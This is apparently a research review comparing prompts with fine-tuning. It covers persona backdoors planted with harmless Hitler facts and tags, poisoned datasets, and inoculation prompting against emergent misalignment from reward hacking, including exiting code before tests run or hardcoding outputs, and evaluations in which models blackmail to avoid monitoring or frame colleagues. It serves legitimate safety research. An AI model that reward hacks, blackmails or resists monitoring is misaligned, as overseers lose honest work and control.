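Training on some wrong targets does very little harm. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned base models on either the roughly 22,000 solutions with correct final answers or the roughly 26,000 with wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct solutions, and 94.7% of their improvement over the base models.

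The models improved even on the problems in their training set. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered about 13% of those problems correctly before training and 34.6% after training on wrong solutions. After training on correct solutions instead, it answered 36.4%.

Most of the target text was probably fine, so this is a less serious exception to the rule about target text than it looks. A long solution with a wrong final answer can contain hundreds of reasonable steps and one slip, and the loss covers all of them. The mistakes also varied between problems, so they didn't teach one consistent wrong method. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Wrong numbers and answers within the steps did little harm, but inserting, deleting or shuffling whole steps made training less effective. A one-word sentiment label, by contrast, comes with no sound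 reasoning for the model to learn from when the label is wrong.

Researchers had made a similar claim about reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when its answer matches the recorded answer. The recorded answer only determines which of the model's solutions training reinforces, so it is neither conditioning text nor target text. Earlier work reported that a model trained on entirely wrong recorded answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers.

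Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the automatic checker had failed to recognize other correct answers because of their format. After these were removed, training on wrong answers lowered accuracy by 8.5% to 10% compared with training on correct ones. The result was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. Training with random numbers as the recorded answers left the model's accuracy well below where it started.

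The first thing to check in any study of this kind is how wrong the supposedly wrong data are. Yu and colleagues also relied on an automatic checker, so some of the solutions they treated as wrong may have been right. That seems unlikely to fully explain a result as large as theirs, but it could explain part of it.

### Descriptions against demonstrations

Meinke and Evans trained a model on statements about its own behaviour, which none of the experiments above did, and included conflicting demonstrations in the same training set. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on dialogues in which the assistant refused to give advice about body parts but gave advice about household objects. For example, a reply about an infected ear would begin with "Sorry", and a reply about a broken chair would begin with "Sure".

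In each run, the dialogues left out four body parts and four objects. Separate descriptions said that chatbots should answer questions about two of these body parts and two of these objects, and refuse questions about the rest. GPT-4 wrote 200 phrasings of each instruction. Each description followed an empty prompt, so the whole description was target text.

The 24 dialogues alone were enough to teach the pattern. Models trained only on them chose correctly between "Sorry" and "Sure" for 95% of questions about the omitted items. To measure what the descriptions added, Meinke and Evans compared the log-odds of the two words in a model $M$ trained on both kinds of data and a model $D$ trained only on dialogues:

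$$\text{effect}=s\left[\ln\frac{p_M(\text{Sure})}{p_M(\text{Sorry})}-\ln\frac{p_D(\text{Sure})}{p_D(\text{Sorry})}\right],$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the description favours answering and $-1$ if it favours refusing. A positive effect means that the model moved in the direction of the description.

Over 20 runs, the average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94. The paper equates this with raising the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, which overstates the effect. An increase of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by $e^{0.58}\approx1.79$, which raises a probability of 1% to about 1.8%. The top of the interval would raise it to only 2.5%, and reaching 3% would take 1.12 nats.

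The same shift would matter more if the model were equally likely to refuse or not, since it would raise a probability from 50% to 64%. The descriptions seemed to have almost no effect here partly because the dialogues had made the model so likely to refuse.

Meinke and Evans also added descriptions that matched the dialogues, to give the model evidence that descriptions were reliable. The effect was 0.42 nats, no larger than without the added descriptions.

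### Checks against word matching

A model could shift in the right direction without using the meaning of a description. For example, if "Italy" often appears near "female" in the training data, "Italy" in a prompt might make "female" more likely. Meinke and Evans tested for this in a separate experiment on the gender of teachers, but didn't run the same checks on medical advice.

In this experiment, the demonstrations were short profiles of teachers. About 80% of those from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. Descriptions then said that nearly all teachers in a country omitted from the profiles were of one gender. Half of the descriptions were phrased negatively (for example, that a country had almost no male teachers), so that "male" and "female" appeared about equally often. This table gives the effects in nats.

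| Version of the experiment | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and test prompt both name the country | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Test prompt names the capital instead | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities, test prompt names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

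The effects got smaller but stayed positive. In a further check, the 7-billion-parameter Llama had to write the teacher's name before the gender, and the effect was 0.87. These results make simple word matching an unlikely explanation, but looser associations, such as between "women" and "female" or Rome and Italy, could still produce some of the effect without anything like reasoning.

Some of these effects are sizeable. An increase of 1.46 nats would raise a probability of 20% to about 52%. Model size made less difference than one might expect. The effect was 0.31 for the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 0.4 billion parameters, not far below the 0.52 for the largest. The effect was also larger for the smaller Llama model than for the bigger one.

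In a third experiment, which used weather reports, descriptions shifted GPT-3's forecasts for omitted months by 0.34 nats. The descriptions had no measurable effect in a variant where sunny and rainy years alternated.

A few descriptions that barely change a model's behaviour on their own could still make later demonstrations more effective, if the two agree. In an experiment in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o first trained on descriptions of Axolotl, a fictional chatbot that favours words beginning with a vowel. It then trained on replies that came closer to this style in each round. Half of its words began with a vowel after four rounds, while a model that had not trained on the descriptions took seven rounds to reach that share.

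### The missing prompt comparison

Meinke and Evans never put their statements in the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the weak effect comes from placing the statements in training data. If the instruction to answer questions about ears had been in the prompt, the same model might have followed it every time, or it might still have ignored it after so much training to refuse.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to measure the difference, although they tested only descriptions in prompts. They count how many examples a model would need, in place of a description, to predict equally well. In a regression problem with five unknown weights, a precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 examples to an ideal Bayesian predictor that has seen no examples. If there is a 10% chance that the description is about a different problem, it is worth fewer than five. The value of this less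 reliable description rises to about 84 examples once the predictor has 100 examples to check it against.

Applied to training data, the same measure would give the number of extra dialogues needed to match the effect of a set of descriptions. It could also show whether a description is less useful in the training set than in the prompt.

The language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested fell well short of the ideal predictor when they had to answer immediately. All of them made too little use of very precise descriptions, and most came close to the ideal only when they could reason first. Meinke and Evans measured the medical-advice effect at the first word of the reply, before the model could reason in text, so the lack of reasoning may partly explain their weak result.

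## The same content placed in the prompt and in the training data

In a direct comparison, researchers put the same text in a model's prompt and, separately, in its training data, then ask the same questions in both cases. The few studies of this kind find that capable models usually draw more inferences from text in a prompt, while fine-tuning works better when the test only requires continuing a pattern from the text. Researchers have also found that a prompt test, which takes less compute than training, can sometimes predict what training on a text will do, but only when the text and the test are closely related.

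### Reversed facts and syllogisms

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of their tests used fictional celebrities that Berglund and colleagues had invented for a paper on the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". The model might be trained on text in which Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test then gives the model the description and compares the probability of the right name with those of three wrong names.

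The model was nearly always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on the same dataset it was nearly always wrong, even though guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The dataset also included celebrities whose names came after their descriptions in some examples, and the fine-tuned model always favored those names. Training had rewarded it for producing them after a description, but never for producing Daphne Barrington's name there.

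The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for statements about invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each of 100 such statements appeared ten times in the training data, and the test question was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the prompt much less effective, so the near-perfect score probably depended partly on ordinary-looking names.

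For syllogisms, the training text contained 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to pick the right conclusion about troff and yomp from six options. It did better than chance after fine-tuning, and much better when the same content was in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may work through word association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might assign a higher probability to "All X include Z" without using logic, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer for most kinds of syllogism.

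Their largest test used about 2,200 short articles describing 110 categories of animals and objects. The facts were real, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". The prompt again did better on reversals and syllogisms, even though it held only an eighth of the articles because longer prompts caused interference. This time fine-tuning also beat chance on reversals, probably because the model could infer the answer from related facts. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can guess that they are birds, even if it has only read that birds include eagles.

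The hardest questions were about categories for which the text gave only the parent category. For example, a model might read only that a new creature is a mammal and have to infer that it is warm-blooded. Models did poorly on these questions with both methods, and the prompt had almost no advantage. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse from the prompt than from fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. The advantage of the prompt therefore depends on how well the model uses its context and how hard the questions are.

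### Adding the inferences to the training data

Since the model could draw many of these inferences from its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write them down and added them to the training set. One method rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. Another put the whole training set in the prompt and asked the model what followed from one document given the others. The added statements all followed from the original data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset did about as well as prompting on the celebrities, and often better on the large set of categories.

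The added sentences worked better when each became a separate training example. If a document states a fact in several ways, the first statement makes the later ones easy to predict, so they add little to the loss and the model learns little from them. Without the added inferences, splitting up the documents sometimes made fine-tuning worse.

This result may help explain why descriptions of behaviour often have weak effects. "Pangolin responds in German" leaves the model to infer what Pangolin would say to a particular question, and fine-tuning is poor at producing such inferences. Documents that spell out the consequences should work better. Paraphrases should too, and they did help in the Pangolin experiment. This is an extrapolation, though, because Lampinen and colleagues tested facts about the world, not statements about the model itself.

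### Rules, similarity and made-up languages

The small transformers that Chan and colleagues trained relied on similarity, not rules, when using their context, so it may seem surprising that prompts do so well. Each item had two features, and the label depended only on the first. The model saw the combinations AX, AW and BW, and then had to label BX. A model that had found the rule would give BX the same label as BW, while one that relied on overall similarity would have no preference, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

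The transformers always followed the rule when the combinations were in the training data, but they chose the two labels equally often when the combinations were in the context. But after training on sequences that could only be solved with a rule, the same kind of network followed rules in context too.

For pretrained language models, Chan and colleagues tested only generalization from context, since testing generalization from weights would have required controlling the pretraining data. A model with 70 billion parameters tended to generalize by the rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion generalized almost entirely by similarity. This fits the poorer results of the smaller Gemini model. Apparently, large-scale training on language teaches models to use their context in ways that small transformers don't learn by default.

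Fine-tuning has the advantage when the test material is of the same kind as the training data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on artificial languages. They wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols, and gave a model between 1 and 1,024 strings with no instructions, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They took new valid strings and made a single edit to each so that it broke the grammar. They measured how reliably the model gave valid strings a lower loss than invalid ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

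All 18 base models tested, which had up to 13 billion parameters, scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of strings, although Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B scored almost as high with the prompt alone.

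The two methods tied when the test strings came from languages with altered grammar rules, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. A good score is hard to interpret here, because a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly wouldn't be expected to accept strings that break it. The tie therefore doesn't contradict Lampinen and colleagues, whose questions had answers that followed from the text.

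Ghosh and colleagues also compared the losses on individual strings under prompting and fine-tuning. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. So the two methods were most alike when neither had taught the model much. Prompting was also more sensitive to the symbols used. With the same grammar, it worked worst on tokens that models had rarely seen in pretraining.

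The amount of data also matters for procedures. Lampinen and colleagues made up a procedure for transforming algebraic expressions, loosely based on derivatives. When there were few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples hardly improved the results from prompting, but fine-tuning kept improving.

### Personas from harmless facts

Training can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published a study of what they called weird generalization. They trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to act as if it came from that century in general, according to a summary in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's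 life, none of which was enough to identify him on its own, and the model adopted his persona on unrelated subjects.

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put the same kind of biographical facts in the prompt instead. Each fact was a short question and answer, such as "Where were you born?" followed by "I was born in Austria near the German border." They then asked the model for its name, birthplace and other personal details, and judged whether it answered as Hitler. Separately, they asked five open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and scored how well aligned the answers were.

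With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B gave Hitler's details half the time, and with 15, almost every time. Its alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53, and fell further with more facts, although none of the facts was about politics or ethics. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also took on the persona, but its alignment fell less.

The prompt could even create a backdoor. The researchers put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with untagged answers in which the assistant said it was an AI. The model then answered as Hitler almost every time the question had tags, and stayed closer to the ordinary assistant when it didn't. Tagging the ordinary answers instead reversed the effect.

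However, three of the datasets from the fine-tuning study (German cities, Israeli dishes and the old bird names) had essentially no effect in the prompt, even with 90 examples. A developer who had tested them only in a prompt would have concluded that they were safe to train on. Berczi and colleagues don't report fine-tuning their own models on these three datasets, so some of the difference could be due to the models.

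### One scale for prompts and training

Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompts and fine-tuning both change how strongly a model favours one persona over the others. In their formula, the effects add up on the scale of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{persona})}{1-p(\text{persona})}=b+\Delta_{\text{training}}+\Delta_{\text{prompt}}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting value, which is well below zero for an unusual persona. The persona becomes more likely than not once the two changes together outweigh $b$.

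The formula adapts one from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow and colleagues. They combined examples in the prompt with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. For $N$ examples and a steering strength $m$, the log-odds are

$$a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $a$ is the effect of steering, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence in the examples, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. Bigelow and colleagues fitted these numbers to the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on five personas. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

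This is strong evidence that the effects of prompts and steering add up, but neither changes the model's weights. Berczi and colleagues replaced the steering term with one for training, and they describe the result as a postulate. They plan to test it by varying the evidence in the prompt and in the training data together.

The formula predicts that a small amount of poisoned data with no visible effect could make a model much easier to manipulate through its prompt. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and, before fine-tuning, a model needs six facts in its prompt to reach even odds. If fine-tuning removes half of the initial deficit, the model needs only a quarter as many facts, or 1.5.

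Some of the evidence fits this account. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt as counter-evidence. After two passes through the training data, the model gave Hitler's details 71% of the time, and the counter-evidence recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the figures were 99% and 14%, which a larger training term would explain.

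Other results don't fit a single sum. In models from the first two passes, four or eight ordinary answers made the Hitler persona more likely, though each should have made it less likely. The researchers suspect that the question-and-answer format triggered behavior learned from the training data before the content could take effect. Models with a tagged backdoor seem to need separate odds for tagged and untagged questions. Tagged counter-evidence reduced the persona from 60% to zero, while untagged counter-evidence raised it from 60% to 72%. If each figure comes from 100 answers, as elsewhere in the study, that rise is only about 1.8 standard errors and could be due to chance.

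The three failed datasets are the most important test. Berczi and colleagues explain the failures by saying that a prompt needs a coherent persona that is common in the pretraining data. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the bird names did produce a 19th-century persona, so the model Betley and colleagues trained must have been able to represent one.

Another possibility is that each bird name gives only weak evidence. If it gave a quarter as much as a fact about Hitler, with the same starting odds and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the number of examples needed would rise from 6 to 96, just above the 90 that the researchers tried. Fine-tuning might not discount repeated evidence in the same way.

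The failures therefore don't refute the formula, since it allows the training term to be large while the prompt term is close to zero. But they make it much less useful for predicting the effects of training from the effects of prompts. Adding the two effects on one scale helps with this only if the size of one helps us estimate the size of the other.

Similar answers also don't show how deeply a persona has changed the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B historical personas such as Charles Darwin through instructions, biographical facts in the prompt, or fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. All three methods changed what the model said much more than they changed the probe's scores.

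On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and true ones score 1, fine-tuning raised the scores of false beliefs from a persona's era by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged such a belief, the fine-tuned model defended it 14% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful advice, which had made the model broadly misaligned, raised the scores of some false claims by 0.28. So a persona in the weights isn't automatically deeper than one in the prompt. The content of the training data and the training method also matter.

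### Predicting the effect of a training example

If a prompt worked like a small training run, a developer could predict the effect of training on an example by putting it in the prompt and seeing how the model's answers changed. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*. They scored each training example by the share of test questions for which having it in the prompt made the reference answer more probable.

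They compared these scores with influence functions, which estimate how training on one example would change the loss on another. The full calculation is expensive, so they used a common simplification. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the estimated influence is

$$\nabla L(z')\cdot\nabla L(z),$$

the dot product of the two gradients. It is large and positive when a training step that reduces the loss on $z$ would also reduce the loss on $z'$. They also took one real training step on each example and measured the change directly.

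The test questions were always instructions from the Alpaca dataset. This table gives the rank correlations with the prompt scores, where 1 means both methods rank the training examples in the same order.

| Training examples | Gradient estimate, Pythia 1B | Gradient estimate, Llama 3.2 3B | One training step, Pythia 1B | One training step, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
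| Questions without a passage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary pretraining text | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The prompt test worked fairly well when the training examples and the test questions were the same kind of task, and hardly at all otherwise. The gradient estimate agreed with the real training step much better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.88 throughout, so the poor results came mainly from differences between prompting and training. For instructions, the correlation also fell as the training example's content became less similar to the test question.

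The bottom row is the closest to planted documents, which look like ordinary pretraining text and are meant to affect a different kind of task. In that row, the prompt test gave almost no information about the effect of training. But the models were small, and the documents were general web text and similar material, not statements about the model's behaviour.

Jiao and colleagues also used the scores to choose data for fine-tuning Pythia. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge the resulting models' answers against the original model's. The model trained on 700 examples with prompt scores above 0.85 won 62.3% of the time, and the one trained on examples chosen by gradient won 63.0%. Scoring the dataset took 10 hours of computing time with prompts and 90 with gradients.

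But the examples with the highest prompt scores, above 0.9, gave a win rate of 51.8%, lower than the 56.7% for examples scoring 0.5 or less. An example can evidently be very helpful in a prompt and still be poor training data. In a separate experiment with linear regression, the agreement between prompts and gradients broke down as the number of examples in the prompt grew. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying poisoned data, since an attacker would normally plant many examples.

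### Choosing prompts for use in training

Inoculation prompting gives researchers another way to check prompt tests against training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data that showed an unwanted behaviour along with a useful skill, and during training they added an instruction asking for that behaviour. For programs written to pass one test, for example, the instruction said that the code should fail on other inputs. This usually reduced the behaviour once the instruction was removed.

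The researchers expected an instruction to work better in training if it could already produce the behaviour in the untrained model. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is likely because the loss on a behaviour is low when the model already shows it during training, so there is less pressure to learn it.

Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction produced the behaviour before training and how well it prevented the behaviour afterwards.

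| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging restaurant reviews by a misleading cue | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Writing toxic replies | Qwen2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Qwen2 7B base | No usable prediction |

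These correlations include neutral and unrelated instructions, which neither produce nor prevent the behaviour. Including them makes sense for weeding out bad candidates, but it probably makes the test look better at choosing between plausible ones than it is.

Some instructions worked worse in training than their effect in the prompt suggested, and others worked better. Three instructions made Gemma agree with wrong answers at a high rate when prompted but didn't work well in training. With Mixtral, putting an example of test-specific code in the prompt produced no such code, yet the same example worked well as an inoculation prompt. With Qwen2, none of the four instructions produced the behaviour before training, but two worked so well in training that the model wrote better code than before, even though all of its training data showed the unwanted behaviour.

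Wichers and colleagues attribute the Qwen2 failure to its lack of instruction tuning. That may be part of the reason, but the same base model gave a correlation of 0.69 for toxic replies. Perhaps it could imitate a rude comment more easily than follow an unusual request about code.

Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better in training than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, prompts that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented broad misalignment from insecure code, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well.

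Riché and colleagues looked at three cases in which a prompt couldn't produce the unwanted behaviour. One model lacked the ability, one refused, and one was a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompts were among the least effective methods in these cases, as the prompt test would predict. An adapter, a small set of added weights trained to produce the behaviour, worked better. The researchers attached it during training and removed it afterwards.

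In the first case, a model was trained to write French in a cipher. No prompt could make the original model do this. It learned almost nothing from 5,000 training examples, but was starting to learn with 50,000. A prompt test would have missed this danger because it can only show what a model can already do.

Content that works in a prompt may not work in another part of the training data, as Jose and Stastny found when they turned an inoculation prompt into documents. The choice of conditioning text can also affect how far a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes experiments on four behaviours and two models in which training under a system prompt far from the model's usual persona led to narrower generalization.

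### Predicting from activations

Activations may predict more than a text's wording does. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." After training, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

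The researchers tried many other system prompts and compared the activations each one produced with the average activations from the inoculated training examples. This similarity had a rank correlation with the misalignment rate of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter model. For similarity between the prompts' texts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. When the suppressed behaviour was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activation similarity and slightly negative for text similarity.

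This method helps find prompts that bring a behaviour back, but it needs the trained model. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) set out to predict the effects of training in advance. They used values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each run changed the model's adherence to 66 values.

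Similarity between the written descriptions of two values correlated at only 0.05 with how much training on one affected the other. Similarity between activations, recorded on responses that followed or opposed each value, correlated at 0.45, where the maximum for a symmetric measure was about 0.89. The comparison is a little unfair to descriptions, because a separate text-embedding model judged their similarity and the trained models never read them. But examples of a value in practice were clearly more informative than its definition even when the same embedding model processed both.

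Wang, Xu and colleagues (*From Data to Behavior*, 2026) tried to predict how training on a whole dataset would change a model. They ran the model on the examples before training it on them, averaged its activations, and added the average to its activations while it answered test questions. The datasets looked harmless, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them, but training on them changed the model's preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

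| Dataset | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in three of four cases, and the right size in two. These results may overstate its accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. For Reagan, the method predicted a mild preference, but the model named him almost every time. For New York City, it predicted the wrong direction.

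## Documents about AI behaviour compared with the same message in a prompt

Some models that learn to cheat on programming tasks also misbehave in situations unrelated to programming. Telling the model in its training prompts that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training models on about 56,000 documents with a similar message, but those models ended up more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents. Other researchers have used documents to change models' behaviour a great deal, so this failure doesn't mean that descriptions have no effect.

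### Cheating that spreads

If the automatic check in reinforcement learning has a loophole, training can teach the model to reward hack. This sometimes leads to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking could have this effect, and that an inoculation prompt was the most reliable remedy they tried.

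Jose and Stastny built an open-source version of the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would normally fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. The system prompt described both tricks.

For the inoculated runs, they added a short passage to this prompt. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In the other, they asked it to reward hack at every opportunity, because this would help the developers understand their training environments, and called this behaviour helpful and aligned.

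They then measured misalignment in three ways. An automated auditor held conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge scored them on eight scales. In a second test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In a third, it could frame a human colleague for a compliance violation to expand its own role. The overall score is the average of these ten measures.

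Without the added passage, misalignment rose as the models learned to hack. With it, the models still learned to hack but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

### The message in documents

The documents contained about 200 million tokens, and Jose and Stastny mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web documents. Their documents presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws in their systems. One of these was an invented magazine article from 2035 about how AI companies had come to value systems that find loopholes.

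The researchers checked whether the model had absorbed this view before any reinforcement learning. They asked direct questions, set tasks where the view was only indirectly relevant, and had the model judge examples of reward hacking from the training runs. They also challenged it, for instance with a system prompt claiming that it had just been trained on something false, or with another model arguing against the view for four turns. In every test, the model favoured the documents' view more often than the original Llama did.

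The model then went through the same reinforcement learning. The four runs that learned to hack after training on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The two ranges don't overlap, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest the test can produce with so few runs.

Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the score on the blackmail test from about 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny don't know why. That rise adds 0.09 to an average of ten measures. The table shows the average of the other nine.

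| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Even on this measure, misalignment rose about four times as much with the documents. The top row also suggests that the effect the inoculation prompt was meant to prevent was small, so its success is less impressive than it sounds.

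The inoculation prompt still worked on the model trained on the documents, although the version about passing the grading script was unreliable. A few sentences in the prompt therefore achieved what training on 200 million tokens of documents had not.

### New associations and old ones

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can create a new association but can't easily override an old one. Pretraining on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens has presumably linked reward hacking with bad character, and a much smaller set of documents changes the model's statements about hacking without breaking that link.

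Jose and Stastny tested the first half of this explanation by training Llama on about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) saying that AI systems that reward hack tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. After this training, learning to hack made Llama much more likely to give consequentialist reasons on a test of moral dilemmas. The documents alone did not have this effect, and learning to hack did not make the original Llama noticeably more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny also cite work by Li and colleagues, in which documents linked unrelated traits, such as certain cheese preferences and pro-American values, and later training in one trait brought out the other.

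These results show that documents can affect what a model learns from later training. They are weaker evidence that the age of an association is what matters, because there is a simpler explanation: the model may have mostly learned which ideas appear together. The documents in the control experiment repeatedly mentioned reward hacking alongside consequentialism, and the inoculation documents repeatedly mentioned it alongside misalignment. Although the inoculation documents denied that reward hacking and misalignment were connected, they could have strengthened the link they were supposed to break, as Jose and Stastny themselves suspect. Testing documents that praised reward hacking without mentioning misalignment would help separate the two explanations.

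The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used one model and one training environment, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their control experiment also doesn't identify which difference between the two sets of documents was decisive.

### How fair the comparison is

The prompt and the documents had similar messages but different text. The sample documents mostly praise AI systems that find a loophole and report it to their developers, but during reinforcement learning the model exploited loopholes without reporting them. A model could accept everything in the magazine article and still consider this cheating, whereas the second inoculation prompt explicitly asked for it. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. Putting the documents themselves in the prompt would have shown whether the wording or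 the placement made the difference, but they didn't do this.

Timing is another problem. The inoculation prompt was present while the model learned to hack, and absent from the misalignment tests. It could have worked in two ways:

- The model treats hacking as something the developers asked for, so learning to hack doesn't push it towards a bad character.
- The model does learn to misbehave, but mainly when the inoculation prompt is present.

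Documents can work only in the first way, because their effect on the weights is present both during and after reinforcement learning. If the prompt works mainly in the second way, the documents could not have matched it. Kwon and colleagues' results on harmful advice suggest that the prompt does work in the second way, because their inoculated models misbehaved far more often once the prompt returned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context.

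This can't be the whole explanation. The runs without inoculation also had a distinctive system prompt, which described the two tricks, and the misalignment tests used different prompts. If a distinctive prompt were enough, those models would have tied their misbehaviour to it, but they still became more misaligned. The content of the added passage must therefore have mattered.

The benefit of inoculation prompts has also been hard to reproduce. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with six additions to its system prompt. They saw no clear benefit from inoculation, and the highest rates of misalignment on the blackmail and framing tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. But they did only one run per prompt, and the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude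 much, a point accepted in a reply to a comment under their post. They also used a training penalty that, judging by their later runs, may itself have reduced emergent misalignment.

The effect that inoculation is supposed to prevent doesn't always appear either. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a variety of programming environments. Both models learned to reward hack and did so in new environments too, but neither became egregiously misaligned. A study that finds no benefit from an inoculation prompt therefore needs to show that there was enough misalignment to prevent.

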